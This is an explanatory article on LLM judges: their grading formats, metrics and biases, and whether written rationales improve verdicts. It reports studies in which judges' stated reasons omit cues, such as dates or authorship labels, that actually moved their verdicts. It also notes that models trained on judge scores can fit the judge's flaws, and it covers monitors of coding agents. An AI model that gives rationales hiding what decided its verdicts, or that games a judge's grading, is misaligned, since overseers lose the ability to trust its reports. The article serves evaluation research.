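# LLM-as-a-judge evaluation: how judges are gamed and why their explanations can mislead

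## What is an LLM judge, and what does it return?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text written by another language model. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They continue the text they are given, so anyone can get a grade by entering the material with an instruction to grade it. The practice, usually called LLM-as-a-judge, spread quickly from 2023 on. Researchers use it to compare models, and AI companies use it to train new models and monitor products already in use.

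The graded text is the *candidate*, and the judge's decision about it is the *verdict*. Many judges also write a *rationale*, a short explanation of the verdict. The rationale may not give the real reasons for the verdict, but people often take it as evidence that the verdict is sound.

### One grading call

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the full text of its grading prompts, the simplest of which has three parts. It begins with instructions to act as an impartial judge, consider the response's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a short explanation, and then rate the response from 1 to 10 in a fixed notation. The user's question comes next, followed by the response to be graded, with markers showing where it starts and ends. The judge replies with its explanation and then its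 rating, and a program searches the reply for the notation and stores the number.

The six criteria in that call have no definitions, so the meaning of "depth" and its weight relative to accuracy depend on the judge. The judge also receives the candidate in the same stream of text as the instructions, including anything the candidate's author put in it.

Other calls add to these parts or leave some out. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, treat every judge as one function:

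(result, explanation, feedback) = judge(type of grading, criteria, candidate, reference answer)

The reference answer is optional. Feedback means suggestions for improving the candidate, which matter mostly when someone intends to revise it.

### The same answer in three formats

A quiz question from *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a judge's output depends on the type of grading. The question is who the five Tudor monarchs were, excluding Lady Jane Grey. The correct answer is Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. Suppose a model answers "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth". The verdicts below are invented, but each is reasonable.

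| Format | What the judge has to do | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | Rate this answer from 1 to 10 | 7 |
| Pairwise comparison | Choose between this answer (A) and a rival (B) that lists James I in place of Henry VIII | A |
| Classification verdict | Label this answer correct or incorrect | Incorrect |

The 7 gives partial credit, but the scale doesn't define what a 7 means. The A means only that the judge preferred the answer to a rival that names a Stuart king. The label depends on whether "Edward" without a number is acceptable. It isn't under the guidelines that Thakur and colleagues gave their human graders, but their LLM judges often failed to reject such under-specified answers. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing but only 34% of the under-specified ones. For Llama-3 70B, the figures were 97% and 23%.

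The formats also differ in cost. Pointwise scoring needs one call per answer, while comparing every model with every other soon becomes expensive, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The formats differ in reliability too, and a verdict in one does not always hold in another. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet choose the second when it sees them side by side.

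A newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each allowed answer, such as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, with no written rationale. Most of these judges are language models that developers have retrained to give probabilities instead of text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares typed decision models with ordinary judges. The typed models are far cheaper to run.

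### Reference answers and rubrics

Without help, a judge must be able to produce the right answer to grade a factual one, and sometimes even that is not enough. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a word problem about a man who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, along with two candidate answers, $115 and $295. GPT-4 chose $295 and called it correct. Its rationale correctly calculated the three subtotals ($100, $90 and $90) but then added them up to $295. When asked the same question without the candidate answers, GPT-4 correctly answered $280.

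The remedy is a *reference answer*, a known correct answer that the judge can compare with the candidate's. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ten mathematics questions, each graded with the two candidates in both orders. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When they told it to solve the problem itself before grading, the failures fell to 6, but in many cases it still copied the candidate's mistake into its own working. When they had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call and then supplied that solution as the reference, the failures fell to 3. Ten questions is a tiny sample, but the drop is probably too large to be luck. The technique has remained in use, and one of the judges tested in *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, writes its own reference answer before it analyses the two candidates.

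Essays, summaries and advice have no single correct answer, so judges are usually given a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often with a description of what each mark requires. A rubric helps only to the extent that its wording is settled. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) compared how three studies defined one criterion, fluency, when testing judges against the same set of human-graded summaries. One study used the human graders' definition with an irrelevant remark added, another wrote its own, and the third gave none. The human graders had marked from 1 to 5, while the judges used scales with maximums of 3, 5, 10 or 100. All three studies reported results for "fluency", but it is doubtful that they measured the same thing.

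### Why judges replaced human graders and word counts

Before 2023, developers had two main ways to grade free text. They could pay people, which was slow and expensive, or they could count words. The standard word-counting measures, BLEU and ROUGE, score a text by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written reference. This works passably for translation but poorly when there are many good ways to say something. For example, "the talks collapsed" and "negotiators failed to agree" report the same event but have no words in common.

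Two papers from 2023 made the case for judges. In the earlier one, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, graded news summaries on four criteria, among them coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the model a definition of the criterion, had it write out its own list of evaluation steps, and then asked for a score. Plain scores turned out to be coarse, because the model gave whole numbers and one digit, often the 3, dominated. So they weighted each possible score by its probability:

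score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

If the model gives a 3 with probability 0.6, a 4 with 0.3 and a 5 with 0.1, the final score is 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.5. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking for the score twenty times. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Versions of ROUGE, which counts matching words, reached 0.17 to 0.21. GPT-4 did much better, but a correlation of 0.51 is still too low for it to replace human raters.

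MT-Bench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, did more to win people over to LLM judges. It has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of comparisons, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Researchers have since quoted the first pair of figures, usually as proof that an LLM judge is as good as a person.

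The average agreement between the judge and human voters partly reflects easy pairs, since agreement ran from about 70% when the two models were of similar strength to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. Human votes are also an unreliable standard. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that researchers in this field have never settled on how to collect human judgments. If the ratings are muddled, a judge that matches them reproduces their flaws.

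In tests that Lukassen and colleagues ran in October 2026, a thousand pairwise judgments cost $0.31 with Claude Haiku 5.5, $2.59 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Where judges work today

Benchmarks remain the most visible use of LLM judges. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, is typical of current practice. Each judge receives one question and one response, and returns a label (aligned or misaligned) and a rating from 1 (best) to 9. The four judges come from the same model families as the models that wrote the responses.

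Judges also supply the signal in training, which *FairJudge* (2026) treats as one of their two established roles, alongside evaluation. In reinforcement learning, the model under training, called the *policy*, writes answers, the judge grades them, and the training algorithm makes highly graded answers more likely. Many developers grade with a reward model, a language model converted to output a single score for each answer. A judge that writes text can also do the grading, using a rubric that people can read and change. A fault in the judge matters more in training than on a benchmark, because the policy can learn it. Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model tuned on a judge's scores could end up fitted to the judge's criteria instead of the real ones.

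The third use is monitoring, where a judge reads a deployed product's outputs and flags those that fall short. Companies publish little about how these judges perform. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites hundreds of documented deployments with judges in the production pipeline. One is at the delivery company DoorDash, which uses language models to evaluate its search result pages.

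### How to measure whether a judge is right

Take 100 answers that a careful person has already marked, and let a judge label them as well. The numbers are made up.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 76 | 4 |
| Person: incorrect | 14 | 6 |

The two agree on 76 + 6 = 82 answers. An agreement of 82% looks respectable, but both of them say "correct" most of the time and would often coincide by luck. The person says it for 80% of the answers and the judge for 90%, so two graders with those habits and no knowledge of the answers would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. *Cohen's kappa* removes that share:

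κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge is poor by this measure. *Scott's pi* is a similar measure that computes chance agreement slightly differently. Thakur and colleagues used it and found the same contrast with real judges. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59.

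The *false-positive rate* is the share of bad answers that the judge accepts as good. In the same table, the person rejected 20 answers and the judge passed 14 of them, so the rate is 70%. Anyone who uses a judge to keep bad answers out needs this number first, and neither the 82% nor the kappa shows it.

The correction for chance matters less when good and bad answers are evenly mixed. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with one known to be better, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 picked the better answer 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. On MT-Bench, they report much wider gaps between raw agreement and kappa, of 34 to 41 percentage points across 21 judges. Most of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa keeps them in. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally common verdicts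 (A, B and tie), correcting for chance would lower a raw agreement of 0.85 only to about 0.78, and they found kappas near 0.48.

For scores, the usual measure is *correlation*, which measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Spearman's version uses only the ranking. If people rank four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge's scores rank them 1, 2, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.8. A judge that scored every answer two points too high would still have a perfect correlation of 1, because the order would not change. Correlation is therefore a fair test of a judge used for ranking, but a bad one if its scores will be compared with a pass mark. Mistral 7B, one of the weaker judges in the study by Thakur and colleagues, had a pi of only 0.66 on individual answers, yet its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking.

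### Position, length and self-preference

Judges react to *cues* that should not affect a grade, such as a label naming the author or an answer's position on the page. Three such biases have long been documented, but the newest judges do not show them the way judges did in 2023.

*Position bias* is a preference for the answer in a certain position. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its choice in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Strong judges have improved a lot since. Lukassen and colleagues found that for five judges from 2026, a swap changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond those that change when the same call is repeated. For two judges of the 2024 generation, the figures were 37 and 21. The bias returns when the choice is close. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*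 (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues made four judges choose between summaries of equal length and nearly equal content, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, and the judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. These judges were also smaller or older than the best models of 2026, so closeness may not be the whole explanation.

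*Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer answer. In the same study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When Zarei and colleagues held all summaries to a fixed share of the article's length, the slightly longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. Deliberate padding no longer seems to work on strong judges. All five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked padded answers down, and even rejected better answers because they were padded. Formatting can still sway judges, though. In *Judging the Judges* (2026, not the study of the same name by Thakur and colleagues), four of five judges preferred the version of an answer with headings, bullets and bold type in 73% to 97% of cases, compared with 57% for human readers.

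*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, is the most disputed of the three. A judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better, or because it repeats in grading the mistake it made in answering. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to pick its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from a comparable model. Recent results conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the authors' names made almost no difference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models grade selections instead of written text, which removes traces of style. Self-preference vanished when the judges were not told whose selection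 they were grading. When selections were labelled, judges raised the scores of those marked as their own and lowered those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them. Both results make sense if judges respond to signs of authorship, such as the style of a medical answer, which are missing from an unlabelled selection.

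## Does writing an explanation make the verdict better?

The MT-Bench grading prompt has the judge write a short explanation before giving its rating. Many later prompts keep that order because their writers hope a judge that sets out its reasons will grade more carefully. Written reasoning greatly improves some judges on some tasks, has no effect on others, and lowers accuracy in some set-ups.

### Before the verdict, after it or out of sight

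A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on all the text so far. A program then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text, and the process repeats. A verdict such as "7" or "A" is usually a single token, and only the text before that token can affect it.

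A rationale written after the verdict had no influence on it. Once the judge has printed "7", it writes the rationale as a continuation of text that already gives the answer a 7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out that such a rationale also leaves out the other possible verdicts, even if one of them was nearly as likely. The paper suggests having the judge write several rationales, each following a different verdict.

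A rationale that comes before the verdict can influence it, though it may still leave out what really decided the grade.

Many newer models write out long reasoning, also called thinking, before they reply, and developers train them to do this well. The user typically sees only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. A judge of this kind may print its verdict before its explanation and still have reasoned at length before both. The printed explanation is then a new text, separate from that reasoning.

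Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared judges that explained before giving a verdict, explained afterward, or gave only a verdict. Two fairly small models judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a single rubric criterion, giving a true-or-false verdict each time. The researchers took the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct label. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate approach in five of eight settings. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then reach the wrong verdict because of it.

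The verdict-first judges' lead in five of eight settings is modest. Compared with judges that explained first, they recognised more of the criteria that answers met, but they also passed more of the criteria that answers failed. Putting the verdict first could therefore be a poor choice for anyone using a judge to keep out bad answers. When the verdict came first, the explanation also supported it more often in seven of the eight settings, which is unsurprising, since a model can fit its explanation to a verdict it has already written.

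### The most likely score and the expected score

A printed score leaves out most of what the model computed. Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5, with these probabilities for each score:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.45 |
| Answer B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 | 3.55 |

The most likely score is the *mode* of the distribution, and the expected score is its *mean*, the probability-weighted average that Liu and colleagues used in *G-Eval*. The mean is 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.45 = 4.45 for answer A and 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.55 = 3.55 for answer B. A program that reads only the most likely score reports a tie, although the judge's probabilities clearly favour A. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves more generally that two different distributions can have the same mode but different means. The mean loses information too, since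 a 100% probability of 3 and an even split between 2 and 4 have the same mean. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for combining several judges, therefore pools their full distributions and computes an expected score only at the end.

Yes-or-no verdicts work the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes and divides that sum by the total probability of the yes and no tokens. A judge at 0.51 and a judge at 0.99 would both usually print "yes", but the second verdict is much firmer.

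*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that grade answers about images, describes the main difficulty in extracting these probabilities. Written reasoning contains other digits, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts", so the program has to look for the digit that follows "Score:" and needs a fallback when the judge has not kept to the format. Some companies also return only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so the program has to assign a tiny made-up probability to any score outside that list. If a company returns no probabilities, the user can ask for the score many times and average the replies, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4. Averaging may partly explain why Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges agreed better with people when their verdicts were sampled at random than when the program always took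 the most likely token.

### How a short explanation can lower accuracy

Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice between mode and mean matters, with and without written reasoning. Their four judges were GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B). In separate formats, each judge scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, scored two answers in the same call, or named the better of two. The judge either wrote a brief explanation before its verdict or gave the verdict straight away. The test pairs came from RewardBench and MT-Bench, and a tie counted as half right.

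The mean of the judge's score distribution beat the mode, its most likely score, in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored answers one at a time without an explanation, using the mean instead of the mode raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Ties explain nearly all of this gain. Llama's most likely scores were equal on 35% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The mean was right on 69% of those pairs, 19 percentage points above the 50% credit for ties. That accounts for about 6.7 points of Llama's 7.1-point overall gain.

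When judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, the judge did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. For the four judges scoring one answer at a time on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode, so someone who looks only at the printed score could easily miss the loss from explanations. Explanations helped GPT-4o slightly by the mode (85.1% against 84.0%) but hurt it slightly by the mean (87.4% against 88.0%).

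Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to narrowing. A judge could write many different rationales for the same answer, and its overall distribution of scores is an average over all of them:

p(score) = Σ p(rationale) · p(score | rationale)

A judge might score an answer that is clear but contains a small error. If half of its possible rationales focus on the error and lead to a 3, and the other half praise the clarity and lead to a 5, the average score is 4. But in any single run, the judge writes one rationale and then gives a 3 or a 5 with near certainty. Its uncertainty was about which rationale to write, so once the rationale is written, the score distribution no longer reflects that uncertainty and its mean is close to its mode.

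The measured spreads fit this account. For GPT-4o scoring single answers on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the score distribution was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one. It also shrank in every other reported combination. A judge that has checked the arithmetic and found a mistake ought to be more certain, so a narrower distribution isn't bad in itself. But dropping the explanation helped the mean much more than the mode, which is better evidence that useful information was lost.

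Wang and colleagues tried only one prompt per format and took a single rationale each time. They did not test whether averaging over many rationales would restore the lost spread. Their judges were models from 2024 that had not been trained to reason at length.

The small judges, however, needed the explanation when they had to choose the better of two answers. Without it, Prometheus's score on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

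### Judges trained to reason

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used three small models from the Qwen 3 family, which can run with or without a thinking stage. The same model can therefore be compared with itself. The judges chose between two answers from RewardBench, with each pair shown in both orders. These are the accuracies of the largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model):

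| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| No thinking, with a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Thinking added about 10.5 points on average and used 1.8 times the computation. Showing the judge seven worked examples instead added 4.5 points and used eight times as much. Thinking also made the verdicts more consistent. The share that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped rose from 83% to 91%.

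Thinking helped much more in some categories than in others. The easy Chat pairs left almost no room for improvement, while accuracy on the Reasoning pairs, which consist of mathematics and code, rose by 19 points. On Safety, a rubric improved accuracy more than thinking did. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, because deciding whether a refusal was appropriate means applying a policy, and the rubric contains the policy. Thinking also wasn't enough when the judge was too weak. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on both Chat Hard and Safety.

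Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran the same kind of comparison on Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and added two harder benchmarks. The gains from reasoning were again largest in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions they were small, and sometimes negative. In the individual cases the researchers read, reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when it brought in irrelevant considerations. The potential benefit also shrank as the models got larger, because larger models were already more accurate without reasoning.

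### Consistency on easy and hard pairs

Researchers can also test a judge without knowing which answer is right. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test suite of 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and its inconsistency is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different strength. In the hard version, they all come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and so are much closer in quality.

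Thirteen judges took the test twice, once with an explanation before the verdict and once with instructions to give only the verdict. On easy pairs, ten of the thirteen became less consistent without the explanation. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent, some of them by very little. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency on hard pairs rose from 41% to 65% without the explanation, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 47% to 35%.

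The results only loosely support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that weak judges need the explanation and top ones can do without it. GPT-4o mini was among the least consistent judges on hard pairs, yet it improved from 50% to 42% (lower is better) without the explanation. The small Qwen3-4B hardly changed, while the larger Qwen3-30B got much worse. Some of the judges, such as DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which presumably still did their hidden reasoning when told not to explain.

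A judge can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, because it can pick the worse answer in both orders. But among the thirteen judges, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors on pairs with known answers, so consistency is a fair guide when choosing between judges. It is weaker evidence that changing the prompt has made one judge more or less accurate.

Feng and colleagues also had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, and inconsistency fell by 16%. The text that helped here was a fixed standard, written before the judge saw any pair, which suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from criteria that shift from one comparison to the next.

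### Strong judges gain little

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared how well 16 models spot harmful behaviour by coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. These judges read 2,904 records of coding sessions into which the researchers had inserted failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions. They rated the severity of each from 1 to 10, once with thinking off (or at its minimum, for two models that can't switch it off) and once with it set high.

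Thinking raised the small judges' rank correlation with the reference ratings by 0.06 to 0.09. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.69 without it. The strongest judges improved little. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.012, reaching 0.90, and GPT-5.5's ranking did not improve. GPT-5.5's ratings did move 0.05 of a point closer to the reference ratings, at an extra cost of $0.10 per record.

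Every judge had to write a detailed, structured rationale in both conditions, and typically gave its first score 60% to 80% of the way through its output. The comparison is therefore between a written rationale alone and one with hidden thinking added, and it does not show that strong judges can grade well with no reasoning. Apollo suggests that the rationale may already supply most of the benefit, but it did not test the judges without one. The length of the rationale was almost unrelated to the judge's quality. The reference ratings also came from language models, so a high correlation with them partly measures agreement with other models.

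*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) supports the same conclusion for simpler tasks. Lowering reasoning effort had no meaningful effect on accuracy when judges rated texts or checked whether answers were right. Design choices in general mattered more when the material was subjective or ambiguous, such as when judges rated toxicity rather than sentiment.

### Why the results differ

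The findings conflict most sharply on mathematics and code, where Wang and colleagues and Jayarao and colleagues both used RewardBench's Reasoning category. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B score answers one at a time and took the mean of its score distribution as the score. Writing an explanation first lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2%. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy from 77% to 96%.

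Much of the conflict disappears when the format is the same. Qwen was choosing between two answers, and when Llama did that, an explanation raised its accuracy too, from 64.6% to 78.3%. The other two small judges also improved. A likely reason is that, without an explanation, a judge choosing between A and B has to check both answers and compare them before it writes its first token. That is too much for a small model to do in one step, and writing an explanation lets it record intermediate results. A judge that scores one answer has less to do, and any uncertainty shows up in its probabilities, so the mean reflects it.

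The kind of reasoning probably matters too. Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation from models with no special training in reasoning. A judge can write a few sentences of explanation and reach a score without checking anything. Similarly, GPT-4 worked out the right subtotals for the book problem but then added them up to the candidate's wrong total. Qwen has a longer thinking stage, and its developers trained it on problems with checkable answers, so it has a better chance of catching an error.

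Clear instructions can provide some of the same benefit as written reasoning. Yamauchi and colleagues found that reasoning added little once the judge had clear criteria, which fits the success of rubrics on Safety and of fixed criteria in SAGE.

Reasoning is well worth the extra computation for a small judge that compares answers in mathematics or code. For a judge that scores one answer at a time against clear criteria, asking for the score alone and taking the mean uses less computation and is worth trying first. Extra thinking seems to add very little for a strong judge that already writes a structured rationale. *Reasoning Is Not Free* trains a small program to decide, for each pair of answers, whether to switch thinking on within a fixed budget.

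Reasoning and averaging can also be combined. *TRACT* (2025) trains a judge to write out its reasoning and to treat scores as numbers, so that a 4 counts as closer to a 5 than a 1 does. It outperformed earlier methods trained on the same data.

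## Do a judge's stated reasons match what moved its verdict?

A judge may give an essay 8 out of 10 and explain that the argument is clear and well supported. Both remarks can be true even if they had little to do with the score. A *faithful rationale* states what determined the verdict. Reading a rationale isn't enough to tell whether it is faithful, so researchers change something that should not matter, such as a label, and check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions what they changed.

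*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) took this method from earlier work on model reasoning and applied it to LLM judges. According to the paper, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that when something in a prompt biases a model towards an answer, the model's step-by-step reasoning argues for that answer without mentioning the bias. In 2025 Chen and colleagues put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint. Models trained to reason often followed the hint but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning.

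### The cue-swap experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. Take a question and two answers, and keep their wording fixed throughout.
2. Below the answers, add one sentence dating the first answer to 2025 and another dating the second to 1950.
3. Ask the judge to choose the better answer and give a brief reason.
4. Swap the two dates and ask again.
5. Compare the two verdicts, and search both reasons for any mention of the dates.

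Marioriyad and colleagues used 100 pairs of human-written answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with explanations for lay readers, and 100 pairs of human-written short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both set to always pick the most likely token so that random sampling would not change the verdicts.

On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer carried the 2025 date and in 42% when it carried the 1950 date. Only the dates changed, so they account for the 30-percentage-point difference, which the paper calls the *verdict shift rate*. Its other measure, the *cue acknowledgment rate*, is the share of rationales that cite the label as a reason. This rate was zero for both judges, both datasets and every label. The judges cited clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

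Other labels had smaller effects. When one ELI5 answer was labelled as a human expert's and the other as coming from an unknown source, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Dates affected Gemini less, shifting its choices by 16 points on ELI5 and 4 on LitBench, but its choices moved 22 points towards stories labelled as human-written over those labelled as LLM-written.

### How many verdicts changed?

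The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but computes it as the difference between two selection rates, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the dates led GPT-4o to choose the newer answer both times in 45 pairs and the older answer both times in 15. The selection rates could still be 72% and 42%, a shift of 30 points, although 60 verdicts had flipped. With those two rates, the number of flips could be anywhere from 30 to 86.

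The 30-point shift is therefore a minimum, and it is too large to be due to chance. The paper also reports shifts of 4 to 7 points, but these involve only a handful of pairs out of 100 and could easily be due to chance. A shift near zero doesn't prove that a label had no effect.

The acknowledgment rate also has a weakness, because it covers all the rationales, including those for verdicts the label didn't affect. Those rationales can leave the label out and still be faithful. But GPT-4o's verdict depended on the dates in at least 30 pairs, and none of its rationales mentioned them.

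An old date can be a fair reason to distrust a factual answer, so some of GPT-4o's preference may have been sensible, but it should still have included the date in its reasons. The prompt also encouraged the omission. For ELI5, it told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, and the judge had to explain why the chosen answer was better, not what influenced the choice. The reply format put the choice first, so the judge wrote each rationale after giving its verdict. The experiment is good evidence that such rationales are a poor record of what influenced a verdict, but much weaker evidence that judges hide anything.

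### Six judges, two of which named the label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the experiment with six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives results for three of the labels on the LitBench stories. Each cell shows the shift in percentage points, followed by the share of rationales that named the label.

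| Judge | New over old | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |

Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift means the dates decided at least 71 of its 100 verdicts, but none of its rationales mentioned the dates. The risk that old answers are out of date is hardly a reason to judge short stories by their dates.

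On the factual ELI5 answers, two judges mentioned the date more often. Gemma mentioned it in 46% of its rationales and Qwen in 57%, yet their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. A person reading those rationales would at least have had a warning. On the stories, the same two judges hardly ever mentioned the date, though their verdicts shifted almost as much. A judge that mentions a label when grading one kind of text may therefore not mention it when grading another.

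Ethnicity labels showed the reverse pattern. On ELI5, Gemma mentioned them in 25% of its rationales and Qwen in 46%, but the net shifts in their verdicts were only 0 and 3 points. Flips in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Some rationales may also have raised ethnicity only to dismiss it, since the study's measure counts any explicit reference. Or the judges may have cited ethnicity as a factor when it made no difference, which would also be unfaithful. Gender labels had little effect on verdicts and no rationale mentioned them, which is consistent with faithful explanations.

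This study also used 100 pairs per condition and the same net measure. All six judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Newer judges

Labels still affect the verdicts of newer judges. In a study by Chae and colleagues, ten judges favoured selections marked as their own, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average score was 4.9 when selections were labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when they were credited to another model. The main results concern the scores, so they don't show whether the judges' written justifications mention the labels.

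Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, examined judges' criteria as well as their choices. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. Thirteen models then chose the passage that better matched the style. Without labels, the models picked GPT-4's version 49% of the time. This fell to 30% when the passages were correctly labelled as AI-written or human-written, and rose to 64% when the labels were swapped. Plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") had a similar effect. Haverals and Martin also report that the same feature of a passage could count in its favour under one label and against it under the other. A judge's rationale can therefore describe a text accurately while the label determines whether the judge treats the feature described as a strength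 or a fault.

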